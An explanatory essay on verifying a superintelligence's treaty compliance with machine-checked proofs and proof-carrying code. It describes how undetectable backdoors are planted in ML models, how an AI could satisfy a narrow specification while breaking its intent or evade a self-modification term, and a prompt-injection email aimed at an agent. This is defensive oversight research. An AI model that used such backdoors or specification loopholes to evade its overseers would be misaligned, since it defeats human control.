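# Machine-checked proofs in place of reading a superintelligence's code

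## What a proof would replace, and the ideas needed to follow it

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument in steps so small that a computer program can confirm each one. Programmers use these proofs to show that software always meets some condition, such as never reading another program's memory. Some AI researchers want to use them for something much harder, an agreement between humans and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person).

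Suppose the humans and the AI have agreed on a treaty. One of its terms, written in ordinary language, caps the number of chips the AI may use. To reassure the humans, the AI gives them its complete code, and they have to decide how much confidence it justifies.

Reading source code might be very useful between AI systems of similar ability. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, writers on cooperation between AIs often used the idea of AIs checking each other's source code as shorthand for mutual understanding. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. If both players submit the same program, and it cooperates only with its exact copy, the two copies will cooperate. They only need to compare the two texts letter by letter, without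 understanding them. Humans can't do the same with a superintelligence's code because they have no trusted text to compare it with. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) records no practical use of the idea so far, even between machines.

### Why reading the code falls short

A large language model's size alone makes it impossible for a person to read in full. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) put the size at about a trillion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A person who looked at one weight every second would need more than 31,000 years to see them all.

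Reading a neural network's weights patiently would not help much either, because they are not instructions. In ordinary code, a programmer can find the line that enforces a cap and work out what it does. A network's behaviour comes from multiplying and adding an enormous quantity of numbers, and nobody wrote down what any of them is for. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call such networks inscrutable black boxes, though they expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside them, to show how they work.

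Better tools might overcome both difficulties if the author of the code were honest. A dishonest author can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change the program's behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that some backdoors cannot be detected. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few digits, perhaps the last digits of the amount, so it can sell approvals.

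In their definition, an honest training procedure returns a classifier *h*, while a cheating one returns a classifier *h̃* and a key. Anyone with the key can take any input *x* and quickly compute a nearby input *x′* on which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

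How much a cheat can hide depends on what the examiner can see. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor in any model from an examiner who can only submit inputs and read the answers. They use digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The doctored model checks its input for a valid signature and changes its answer when it finds one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the doctored and original models differ.

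The treaty case is closer to their second setting, where the examiner receives every weight and the training data as well. Their constructions for this setting cover two simple kinds of network. A cheating trainer runs the prescribed algorithm faithfully on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To tell these from honest random numbers, an examiner would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. This barrier has little to do with human weakness, since a second AI reading the code for the humans would also face it, as long as the cryptographic assumptions hold.

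Later work has both narrowed and extended the 2022 result. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that the constructions for a fully visible model cover only networks with a single hidden layer, and that in one of them an outsider without the key can outdo its holder. Their own construction works for a large class of deep networks, in which the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The trainer hides a vector *z* such that adding *z* to any input leaves the output almost unchanged, so the key's holder can find two quite different inputs that give nearly the same output. Under standard assumptions, nobody else can find such a pair efficiently. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could do only slightly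 better than guessing whether the model is doctored. The advantage is roughly √(*m*/*n*), which is small when the compression is strong.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot get this kind of secrecy by working only through the labels of poisoned training examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger by repeating the training that taught it to the model. In his experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. This does little to protect the humans in the treaty, because a superintelligence that sets its own weights is not limited to labels, and the humans would have no labelled triggers to learn from.

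Some backdoors can also be removed without being found. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts, wrapping round at a fixed number, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To get *x* + *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it to add the two results. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45 per cent, so repeating this with fresh values of *u* and taking the majority answer makes an error unlikely. For machine-learning models, the method needs the correct answers to have a convenient mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function. No one knows of such a structure in an AI's conduct under an agreement.

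The results on undetectable backdoors show what a cheat could do, not that any existing AI has done it. They still make disclosure less reassuring, because an honest and a dishonest AI could hand over code that looks the same. A backdoor is an input on which the program misbehaves, so a proof that the program keeps a term on *every* input covers the secret ones too, without anyone having to find them.

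### A proof small enough to follow

A formal statement is a string of symbols in a language with exact rules. A formal proof is a list of such statements that ends with the one being proved. Each line must be a definition, an axiom (an assumption everyone accepts at the outset), an earlier theorem, or something that follows from these by a fixed rule. Metamath, a public project with over 26,000 such proofs in the main part of its database, includes a proof that two plus two is four. Its ten lines, from *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999), are given here in ordinary notation.

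| Line | Statement | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 = 1 + 1 | definition of 2 |
| 2 | 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) | line 1, with "2 +" in front of both sides |
| 3 | 4 = 3 + 1 | definition of 4 |
| 4 | 3 = 2 + 1 | definition of 3 |
| 5 | 3 + 1 = (2 + 1) + 1 | line 4, with "+ 1" after both sides |
| 6 | 2 is a complex number | earlier theorem |
| 7 | 1 is a complex number | axiom |
| 8 | (2 + 1) + 1 = 2 + (1 + 1) | brackets may move in a sum of complex numbers (lines 6 and 7) |
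| 9 | 4 = 2 + (1 + 1) | lines 3, 5 and 8 in a chain |
| 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | lines 2 and 9, which share a right-hand side |

Line 2 rests on an earlier theorem that if *A* = *B*, then *C F A* = *C F B*. The checker substitutes 2 for *A*, 1 + 1 for *B*, 2 for *C* and the plus sign for *F*, then compares the result with line 2, symbol by symbol. It checks every other line in a similar way. This requires no understanding of numbers. If somebody changed the last line to 2 + 2 = 5, the substitution would no longer produce that line and the checker would reject it.

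Serious proofs are far longer, and people write them in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Much of this software helps users find the steps of a proof, but only a small part, the kernel, determines whether the result is accepted. In Lean the kernel only checks proofs, so a fault in one of the search tools may waste the user's time but cannot by itself get a false statement accepted. Kernels can be short. The one in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text, had 234 lines at one stage of its construction. The de Bruijn criterion requires that a sceptic be able to inspect the checker or write his own, and he could do either with a program of that size.

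A kernel's acceptance of a proof is only as reliable as the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what it seems to mean. Lean's developers recommend their strictest checking procedure for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", but even that procedure relies on several assumptions. The logic must be sound, and so must the software around the checkers, including the sealed environment that keeps a hostile proof from tampering with the computer. The checkers must not all share a fault, and the statement proved must be the one the humans meant. These are real worries, since in 2026 the developers fixed faults that could let Lean's kernel accept a proof of something false.

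For a treaty, the last line of the proof would be a statement about a program. It might say that the program never uses more than *N* chips at once, on any input. A treaty term like this, written in a formal language so that it is either true or false of a given program, is called a specification.

### Finding, checking and Rice's theorem

The table is easy to check, but someone first had to find its ten lines. Metamath's contributors admit that they did not know in advance to use that particular theorem at line 2; they made intelligent guesses and verified them. A blind search would be hopeless, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and each further symbol multiplies that number by 50. But checking a finished proof takes time roughly proportional to its length, and Tegmark and Omohundro note that a Metamath verifier needs only about 300 lines of Python.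 *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which presents a design in which an AI agent's actions run only if a small checker accepts their proofs, compares this to a puzzle, where checking a solution is easier than finding one.

Because checking a proof is easier than finding one, a superintelligence can search for the proof and humans can check it by computer. A very long proof still takes a long time to check, but that time is spent on computation and requires no insight from the humans.

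The humans can't skip the proof by building a general tester that takes any program and answers yes or no to whether it keeps the term. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the simple example that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it computes the function that adds 1 to a number.

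The reason goes back to the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will end. If such a predictor existed, a program could apply it to its own text and then do the opposite of what it predicted. Rice's theorem follows by a short construction, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives in general form. For any program *X* and input *w*, we can write a new program that, on receiving a number *y*, first runs *X* on *w* and, if that run ends, returns *y* + 1. The new program computes the add-1 function exactly when *X* halts on *w*, so a tester for the add-1 function would solve the halting problem. A tester for the chip cap would solve it too, because we can write the new program to order one chip too many if the run of *X* ends.

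Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could test a program that always stops by trying every input. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) raise this point in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* but find it little help, because there are 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits. Testing every 300-bit input would take more than 10⁹⁰ runs.

Rice's theorem applies to methods that must work for every program, so it does not rule out a proof about a particular one. For example, a program might keep a count of the chips in use and refuse to add any that would take the count above the cap. The count starts at zero and no step can take it above the cap, so the program stays within the cap however long it runs. This is a complete proof, and it relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Melo and colleagues draw the same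 lesson for AI in general. They would build systems from parts with proven properties instead of testing arbitrary systems afterwards, and they suggest a filter that replaces any output a judging function rejects with a harmless one. In a treaty, this approach puts the burden on the AI, which has to write new code with provable properties if it cannot prove anything about its existing code.

### The proposal of Tegmark and Omohundro

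Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, made this division of labour into a general programme for controlling advanced AI. It has four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires.
2. Create the specification that the code must satisfy.
3. Generate code that meets the specification.
4. Generate a proof that the code meets it.

Tegmark and Omohundro observe that machine learning already beats people at the first step for many tasks. They want people to keep control of the second, with AI helping to make sure the specification leaves nothing out. The last two steps take the most work. People have carried out both for seL4, the core of an operating system, with what the paper calls "gargantuan effort", and the plan relies on AI to do such work quickly and at scale. "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker",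 and people would run only code that comes with its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that such code will generally not be a neural network.

Their main reason is that no intelligence, however great, can prove a mathematical falsehood. Other kinds of reassurance depend on the recipient's judgement, which a superintelligence could mislead with fabricated evidence or persuasion. A kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. In a second talk with the title *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) again argued that a 300-line checker can determine whether the proof is valid, even though the code and the proof may both be too long to read.

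As a claim about mathematics, this is hard to fault if the logic is consistent and the checker is correct. But an AI can still prove something true but irrelevant. If the specification counts only the chips in listed data centres, the AI can prove that it respects the cap and rent chips somewhere else. Tegmark and Omohundro also make a larger claim, that a superintelligence cannot *do* what is provably impossible. That holds only if the proof accurately describes the hardware and its surroundings, which a checker cannot confirm by applying rules to symbols.

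Anyone who has to accept or refuse such a proof faces the remaining questions in a fairly fixed order. The program and its proof have to arrive together, in a form humans can check. The humans must then find out which treaty terms a formal language can express and decide who writes the specification. If the code is a neural network, they need to know what anyone can prove about it. Next they have to get the proof, and decide what to conclude if none arrives. If one does arrive, its author may be far better than they are at finding faults in a checker. The Riemann Hypothesis is the case to study for what it means to accept a proof unread. Someone then has to confirm that the machine is actually running the proved program, and the parties have to settle by other means whatever a proof cannot cover.

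## How a program carries its own proof

The idea of delivering code together with a proof about it comes from a humbler problem than a treaty with a superintelligence. Users of a computer sometimes want to install small programs inside the operating system, where they run fastest. A faulty or malicious one could read other people's data or crash the machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that anyone who supplies such a program should also supply a formal proof that it is safe. They called the package proof-carrying code. (The kernel in their title is the core of an operating system, not the kernel of a proof assistant.)

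The producer writes the program and finds the proof, and the recipient decides whether to run the program. In a treaty, the AI would be the producer and the humans would be the recipient.

### From a policy to a proof obligation

The recipient first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains the axioms and rules that a proof may use and a generator, a procedure that turns any program into a proof obligation. It also contains a precondition, which describes the state the recipient promises to set up before the program starts. The recipient can add a postcondition, which describes the state the program must leave behind.

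To design their generator, Necula and Lee imagined a computer that behaves like the DEC Alpha processor they were using, except that it checks before every read or write whether the policy allows access to that address. If the policy doesn't, the computer gets stuck. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. The real Alpha makes no such checks, so the proof has to show that every check would succeed. A program with such a proof behaves the same way on both machines.

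The generator goes through the program from the last instruction to the first. At each instruction, it computes what must be true just before the instruction runs for the condition *Q* to be true just after.

| Instruction | What must be true just before it |
|---|---|
| put the value *e* in register *r* | *Q*, with *e* in place of *r* |
| read address *a* into register *r* | *a* is readable, and *Q* holds with the contents of *a* in place of *r* |
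| write to address *a* | *a* is writable, and *Q* holds for the changed memory |
| jump ahead if *r* = 0 | if *r* = 0, the condition at the place jumped to; otherwise *Q* |
| return | the postcondition |

The obligation is that the condition before the first instruction is true in every state that satisfies the precondition. Necula and Lee proved that if this obligation has a proof, the program never gets stuck and, if it ends, satisfies the postcondition.

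Necula and Lee's example is a table whose entries each hold two words of memory, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Register *r*0 holds the tag's address, and the data word is 8 bytes after it. Necula and Lee wrote a seven-instruction program that adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. The proof must show that *r*0 + 8 and *r*0 + 8 − 8 are readable, and that *r*0 + 8 is writable if the tag is not zero.

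The program was deliberately written to compute the tag's address in a roundabout way, as *r*0 + 8 − 8. In ordinary arithmetic this equals *r*0. But the Alpha's arithmetic wraps round at 2⁶⁴, so the proof may cancel the two 8s only if *r*0 held a valid register value to begin with, from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. The precondition guarantees this. Checking the finished proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

The producer must find the proof, and no algorithm can do this for every program. If part of a program is hard to prove safe, the producer can add a run-time check to the code. This slows the program slightly, but the proof can then rely on what the check establishes.

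The producer must supply an invariant for each loop, because the generator would otherwise go round the loop forever. The generator then treats one pass through the loop as a separate program, with the invariant as both its precondition and its postcondition. The recipient doesn't have to trust the invariant, because a wrong one leads to an obligation that nobody can prove.

When the package arrives, the recipient runs the generator on the program, checks that the enclosed proof proves the resulting obligation, and then runs the program without further checks. The proof is about the machine code itself, so a faulty compiler cannot undermine it. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C, and they noted that programmers who did not trust it could easily write their own, as the de Bruijn criterion requires. One check covers every later run of the program, whereas designs that attach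 a proof to each of an AI's actions need a check for each action.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, which are small programs that check whether each packet of data arriving from a network should go to an application. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It allowed only forward jumps, so every filter would always finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. IP, ARP and TCP, in the table below, are standard formats for network traffic.

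| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of program and proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the programs. A theorem prover that the two researchers called "admittedly a toy" found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds. Sometimes it got stuck until a programmer gave it a fact of arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is at least 0.

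They then compared the filters with three other ways of running untrusted code, using 200,000 packets recorded on a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard method, the BSD Packet Filter, interprets a filter one instruction at a time and checks each memory access. It was about 10 times slower than the proof-carrying filters. They ran about 25 per cent faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code, and were also faster than filters written in a safe subset of Modula-3. Checking the proof takes time at the start, but the TCP filter made up that time after 1,200 packets against the BSD method, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took under half a minute to arrive.

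A few microseconds per packet would matter little to a treaty, but run-time checks have another drawback. When a program is about to break the rules, a run-time check can often only stop it. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former doctoral student of Necula's, calls this an unpleasant surprise that a proof in advance might avoid. Stopping an AI halfway through a task could itself do harm.

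Necula and Lee also considered digital signatures. A trusted compiler could sign the code it produces, and checking a signature would probably be faster than checking a proof. But a signature only shows where a program came from, and the humans in the treaty already know who wrote the code. Someone can also sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. The *Matrix* essay, which proposes that AI agents trade skills as proof-carrying code, adds that a signature gives no protection against honest mistakes.

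The experiment was small, and none of the four filters had a loop. Necula and Lee also tried one routine with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum. The package was 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the invariant by hand because their prover couldn't find it. They considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. They also warned that a proof can grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially when there are long sequences of conditional jumps, though extra invariants can break it into smaller pieces.

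In a treaty, the AI would have to find the invariants, and it should be much better at this than any person.

### Why tampering does no harm

If someone alters the program before the humans check the package, the obligation will almost certainly change too, because the humans compute it from the program they received. The old proof will then no longer match. If someone alters the proof instead, it will usually contain an invalid step or prove a different statement, and the checker will reject it.

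Some altered packages still pass the recipient's check. For example, swapping two instructions may leave the obligation unchanged, and a skilled attacker could replace both the program and the proof. But the recipient accepts the package only if the proof is valid for the new program's obligation. In that case, as Necula and Lee point out, the new program also satisfies the policy.

This guarantee covers only what is in the policy. A saboteur could replace the AI's chip allocator with one that refuses every request, and could easily prove that it never exceeds the cap. The humans would then accept a safe but useless program. To ensure that the program also does its job, they have to include that requirement in the policy, and to know that it came from the AI, they need a signature. They must also keep the policy, the generator and the checker out of the saboteur's reach.

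### Removing the generator from the trusted base

If the generator has a fault, the producer can supply a valid proof of the wrong statement and the checker will accept it. The risk is considerable because generators can be large programs. Appel (2001) reported in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the generator in one Java system had 23,000 lines of C. A generator could in principle be proved correct, but Appel thought a machine-checked proof for a full one would be "a daunting task".

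Appel's solution was to do without a generator. The recipient instead defines, in logic, what each machine instruction does. A state of the machine consists of its registers *r* and its memory *m*, and an instruction relates the state before it to the state after it, (*r′*, *m′*). For example, the instruction that adds registers *j* and *k* and puts the result in register *i* has this definition:

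*r′*(*i*) = *r*(*j*) + *r*(*k*), and *r′*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) for every other register *x*, and *m′* = *m*.

(For a real processor, the plus sign has to mean addition that wraps round.) The definition of an instruction that reads memory also requires the address to be readable. If it isn't, the state has no successor, and the machine is stuck just as Necula and Lee's imaginary computer would be. Writing → for one step and →* for any number of steps, Appel defines a safe state as follows:

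(*r*, *m*) is safe if, whenever (*r*, *m*) →* (*r′*, *m′*), there is a state (*r″*, *m″*) such that (*r′*, *m′*) → (*r″*, *m″*).

A state is safe if the machine can always take another step from it. A program is safe if it starts in a safe state wherever in memory the recipient loads it. To the machine, a program is a list of numbers, so the proof only has to show that this list is safe, and working out that obligation doesn't require 23,000 lines of C.

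The recipient does not have to define every processor instruction. An undefined instruction has no successor state, so a program that might execute it counts as unsafe. Appel notes that leaving instructions undefined may inconvenience producers but cannot endanger the recipient.

Producers still need rules like those in the table above, since reasoning from each instruction's definition would be a lot of work. But they now have to prove those rules and include the proofs in the package. This also lets them use a new method of reasoning without asking the recipient to trust it.

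This approach requires a great deal of extra proof. By 2001, Appel's group at Princeton had about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs and had not finished. One difficulty was describing data that a program can change after creating it. The group needed a record of what type of value each memory location may hold, but their definition of a type referred to these records, which would have required the set of types to be larger than itself. It took them more than a year to find a tentative solution, which replaced the types in the record with code numbers. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, an account of the whole project, getting all the pieces together took from 1999 to 2005 and involved several doctoral theses.

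The proofs were also large. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) measured a sample proof of general facts for use in later proofs about real programs. Written out in full, it had 287,285 lines, but their checker checked it in 9.4 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. They suggested that a producer could send such facts once, after which the proof for each new program could be much shorter.

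This looks like a good trade-off for a treaty. The AI does most of the extra work, and the humans have much less to trust, since the code and definitions in the 2003 system came to under 2,700 lines. But Appel and colleagues write that "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem," so the humans would have to read the definitions very carefully.

A middle way is to keep the generator and prove it correct. In *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues did this with the proof assistant Isabelle, for a generator that makes few assumptions about the programming language or the policy. They tried it on a simple assembly language with a policy against arithmetic overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the space the machine has to store it.

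### A cap of 10,000 chips

An overflow could easily break a treaty. Suppose the treaty caps the AI at 10,000 chips, and a part of its code called the allocator grants or refuses requests for them. The allocator keeps a 16-bit counter *c*, which starts at 0 and can go no higher than 65,535. Larger results wrap round to start again from 0. Below, ⊕ and ⊖ stand for addition and subtraction that wrap this way, while + and − have their ordinary meanings. A request *n* can be any number from 0 to 65,535. To keep the example short, we assume nobody returns chips.

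| Line | Original allocator | Repaired allocator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait for a request for *n* chips | wait for a request for *n* chips |
| 2 | set *s* to *c* ⊕ *n* | set *s* to 10,000 ⊖ *c* |
| 3 | if *s* > 10,000, go to line 1 | if *n* > *s*, go to line 1 |
| 4 | grant *n* chips | grant *n* chips |
| 5 | set *c* to *s* | set *c* to *c* ⊕ *n* |
| 6 | go to line 1 | go to line 1 |

The original allocator checks that the new total is at most 10,000 before granting a request, but the total wraps round at 65,536. Suppose it has granted 9,000 chips and a request for 60,000 arrives. The true total would be 69,000, which wraps round to 69,000 − 65,536 = 3,464. This passes the test on line 3, so the AI gets the chips. It now has 69,000, and since the counter is at 3,464, the allocator would grant another 6,536.

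Suppose the humans had written the specification as "the counter never exceeds 10,000". The original allocator satisfies it. The counter starts at 0, and line 5 changes it only to a value that has just passed the test on line 3. Any correct checker would accept this proof, but the AI would still have almost seven times as many chips as the treaty allows.

The specification should be about the chips. Let *g* be the total number of chips granted, a whole number that never wraps. It appears nowhere in the allocator, so the policy has to define it. It starts at 0 and goes up by *n* whenever the program grants *n* chips. The generator also needs a new rule for grants. Just before a grant of *n* chips, *g* + *n* must be at most 10,000, and *Q* must hold with *g* + *n* in place of *g*.

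The claim "chips granted never exceed 10,000" is false for the original allocator, as the request for 60,000 shows. Therefore, if the logic is sound and the generator is correct, no proof of the claim exists.

The repaired allocator compares the request with the number of chips left. After 9,000 grants, 1,000 are left, so it refuses the request for 60,000. But subtraction can wrap too. If the counter ever reached 10,001, then 10,000 ⊖ 10,001 would be 65,535 and every request would pass. The repair therefore works only if the counter stays at or below 10,000 and agrees with the number of chips granted. This gives the invariant for line 1:

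*c* = *g* and *g* ≤ 10,000.

Starting from the invariant at the end of the loop, the generator works backwards:

| Place in the repaired allocator | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| before line 6 | *c* = *g* and *g* ≤ 10,000 |
| before line 5 | *c* ⊕ *n* = *g* and *g* ≤ 10,000 |
| before line 4 | *c* ⊕ *n* = *g* + *n* and *g* + *n* ≤ 10,000 |
| before line 3 | if *n* > *s*, then *c* = *g* and *g* ≤ 10,000; if *n* ≤ *s*, then *c* ⊕ *n* = *g* + *n* and *g* + *n* ≤ 10,000 |
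| before line 2 | the same, with 10,000 ⊖ *c* in place of *s* |

The invariant must hold at the start, and it must guarantee the condition before line 2 for every possible request. The proof obligation is therefore:

- **Start:** 0 = 0 and 0 ≤ 10,000.
- **Refusal:** for all *c*, *g* and *n*, if *c* = *g*, *g* ≤ 10,000 and *n* > 10,000 ⊖ *c*, then *c* = *g* and *g* ≤ 10,000.
- **Grant:** for all *c*, *g* and *n*, if *c* = *g*, *g* ≤ 10,000 and *n* ≤ 10,000 ⊖ *c*, then *c* ⊕ *n* = *g* + *n* and *g* + *n* ≤ 10,000.

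The start is plainly true, and the refusal merely repeats its own assumptions. The grant takes four steps:

1. Since *c* = *g* and *g* ≤ 10,000, the counter is between 0 and 10,000. So 10,000 − *c* is also between 0 and 10,000, the subtraction does not wrap, and 10,000 ⊖ *c* = 10,000 − *c*.
2. The request passed the test, so *n* ≤ 10,000 − *c*. Adding *c* to both sides gives *c* + *n* ≤ 10,000.
3. Since *c* = *g*, it follows that *g* + *n* ≤ 10,000.
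4. Since *c* + *n* is at most 10,000, it is below 65,536 and the addition does not wrap. So *c* ⊕ *n* = *c* + *n* = *g* + *n*.

This completes the proof, which covers request sequences of any length. If the AI attached the same invariant to the original allocator, the generator would produce a different grant condition, in which the test is *c* ⊕ *n* ≤ 10,000. With *c* = *g* = 9,000 and *n* = 60,000, the test succeeds but *g* + *n* is 69,000, so the grant condition is false.

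An obligation can be false because the invariant is too weak, even if the program is correct. Suppose the AI sent the repaired allocator with the weaker invariant *g* ≤ 10,000, which leaves out the counter. The obligation would then cover a state where *g* is 10,000 and the counter is at 0, and in that state the allocator would grant more chips. The obligation would therefore be false, even though no real run reaches that state and the program never exceeds the cap.

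The humans can rely on the proof without reading the allocator, but they have to read the definition of *g* and the rule for grants, and make sure that the program can get chips only through a grant.

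## Which treaty terms can be stated precisely enough to prove

The chip cap was easy to state formally because "chips granted" is a number and the allocator can raise it in only one way. A real treaty would have other terms too. It might let the AI write only to people on a list, require it to stop on command, or forbid it to cause serious harm. Some terms are almost as easy to state as the cap, but for others nobody has a formula that both sides would be likely to accept.

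### Safety, liveness and information flow

To state a term formally, we can describe a run of a program as a possibly infinite sequence of states, one for each step. Most specifications then define which runs are acceptable.

The cap is a *safety property*. If a run breaks it, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing the program does later can undo the breach. The usual way to prove a safety property is with an invariant, as in the allocator's proof. The name is a little misleading, because a program with many safety properties may still be dangerous.

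A treaty term such as "every inspector who asks a question gets an answer" is a *liveness property*, which means it requires something to happen eventually. The answer could still arrive however long an inspector has waited, so no record of past events can prove a breach. To prove that a program keeps such a term, we look for a whole number that can't go below zero and keeps going down while the inspector waits, such as the number of questions ahead in the queue. Since the number can't go down forever, the inspector must eventually get an answer.

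Humans should be wary of liveness terms in a treaty, since a term that requires an answer eventually would be satisfied by one after a thousand years. Adding a deadline solves this by turning the term into a safety property, which the AI breaks as soon as the deadline passes without an answer. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, for example, a contract can require that the time *t* not go past the deadline *d* while the contract is in force. A controller runs between the AI agent's actions and closes the contract as soon as waiting longer might leave too little time to close it properly.

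An *information-flow property* compares two runs. Suppose the AI must reveal nothing about a protected file, and it sends somebody the number 7. We can't tell from that run alone whether this was a leak, because the answer depends on what the AI would have sent if the file had been different. The specification therefore requires that outsiders see the same outputs in any two runs whose inputs differ only in the contents of the file. To prove this, we can treat two copies of the program as one larger program and look for an invariant that links them, such as "both copies have sent the same messages so far".

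This condition is so strict that even a password checker violates it, because its reply reveals whether a guess was right. The parties would therefore have to list the facts about the file that the AI may disclose. They would also have to define what counts as an output. If the AI answered a second later whenever the file contained a certain name, its messages would be the same in both runs, but someone timing the replies could learn whether the name was there.

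### Nine terms

The table puts nine possible treaty terms roughly in order of how much a proof would need besides the program itself.

| Treaty term | Formula or sketch | Kind | What the proof needs besides the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at most *N* chips | at every moment, *g* ≤ *N*, where *g* is the number of chips granted | safety | a list of every way to get chips |
| Send messages only to listed recipients | at every moment, *R* ⊆ *L*, where *R* is the set of people written to so far and *L* is the list | safety | a list of every channel, and of who receives what goes through it |
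| Make no change to its own code without the other party's key | whenever the code changes to *p*, the AI already holds a signature on *p* that passes the check for the humans' key | safety | the assumptions that nobody can forge a signature and that the key is still secret |
| Reveal nothing about a protected file | for all files *f* and *f′* and all other inputs *i*, output(*f*, *i*) = output(*f′*, *i*) | information flow | a list of everything outsiders can observe, including timing |
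| Obey a stop command within *t* seconds | if the command arrives at time *u*, the AI does nothing after *u* + *t* | safety | a model of how fast the hardware runs and how the command reaches it |
| Delete all copies by day *d* | after day *d*, no device anywhere holds a copy | safety | a complete inventory of devices, and a definition of "copy" |
| Report truthfully | if the AI reports *q*, then *q* is true | safety | a model of whatever the reports are about, and a formal meaning for each report |
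| Cause no serious harm | for every action *a*, the probability of *H* after *a* is at most *ε*, where *H* means serious harm | bound on a probability | a model of the world, including people, and a definition of *H* |
| Respect human autonomy | no agreed formula; perhaps "people choose what they would have chosen without the AI's influence" | comparison of two possible worlds | a model of human choice, and agreement on which influences are wrong |

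Programmers have already written formulas much like those in the first two rows. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* works through a contract in which one company's AI agent arranges a family's trip. At every moment, the contract requires that

spent ≤ 2,000 euros, and disclosed ⊆ {consulate}, and every hotel booked has a rating of at least 7.

"Disclosed" is the set of people to whom the agent has sent the passport. An expert appointed in advance decides the ratings, since no formula can. In an illustrative session, the agent receives an email telling it to send the passport to a strange address. The agent can't do this because it would have to prove a false statement, so the checker doesn't need to detect that the email is an attack.

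The passport clause is a safety property, and by itself it wouldn't stop the agent from hinting at the passport number in a message to a hotel. The design prevents this by never showing the agent the passport's contents. If the agent's inputs don't depend on the file, its outputs can't either. Withholding the file is much simpler than proving an information-flow property of a program that has read it, but it works only if the agent doesn't need the file to do its job.

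A treaty term that bars an AI from changing its own code without a signature resembles what Tegmark and Omohundro call a provable meta-contract, secure hardware that controls how anyone may change other contracts, for instance by requiring a vote. To state the term precisely, the parties have to decide what "code" includes. An AI could leave its code unchanged and write itself a file of instructions, which the same code would then follow. The specification therefore has to count anything the AI will later carry out or learn from as code. For an AI that learns continuously, that could mean asking for a signature every few seconds.

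### Where a term needs a world model

A program controls only what it sends to its hardware. We can verify how those outputs depend on its inputs, but to prove what they will bring about, we also need a world model, a formal description of the surroundings in which the program acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about AI in general.

Even the chip cap needs a small world model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* divides the gap between a program's records and the world into two conditions. *Fidelity* requires the records to remain a correct description of the world while the program runs. *Adequacy* requires every world that fits a permitted record to be safe. If *a* is the number of chips the AI is really using and *g* is the number on record, the argument for a cap of 10,000 has three lines:

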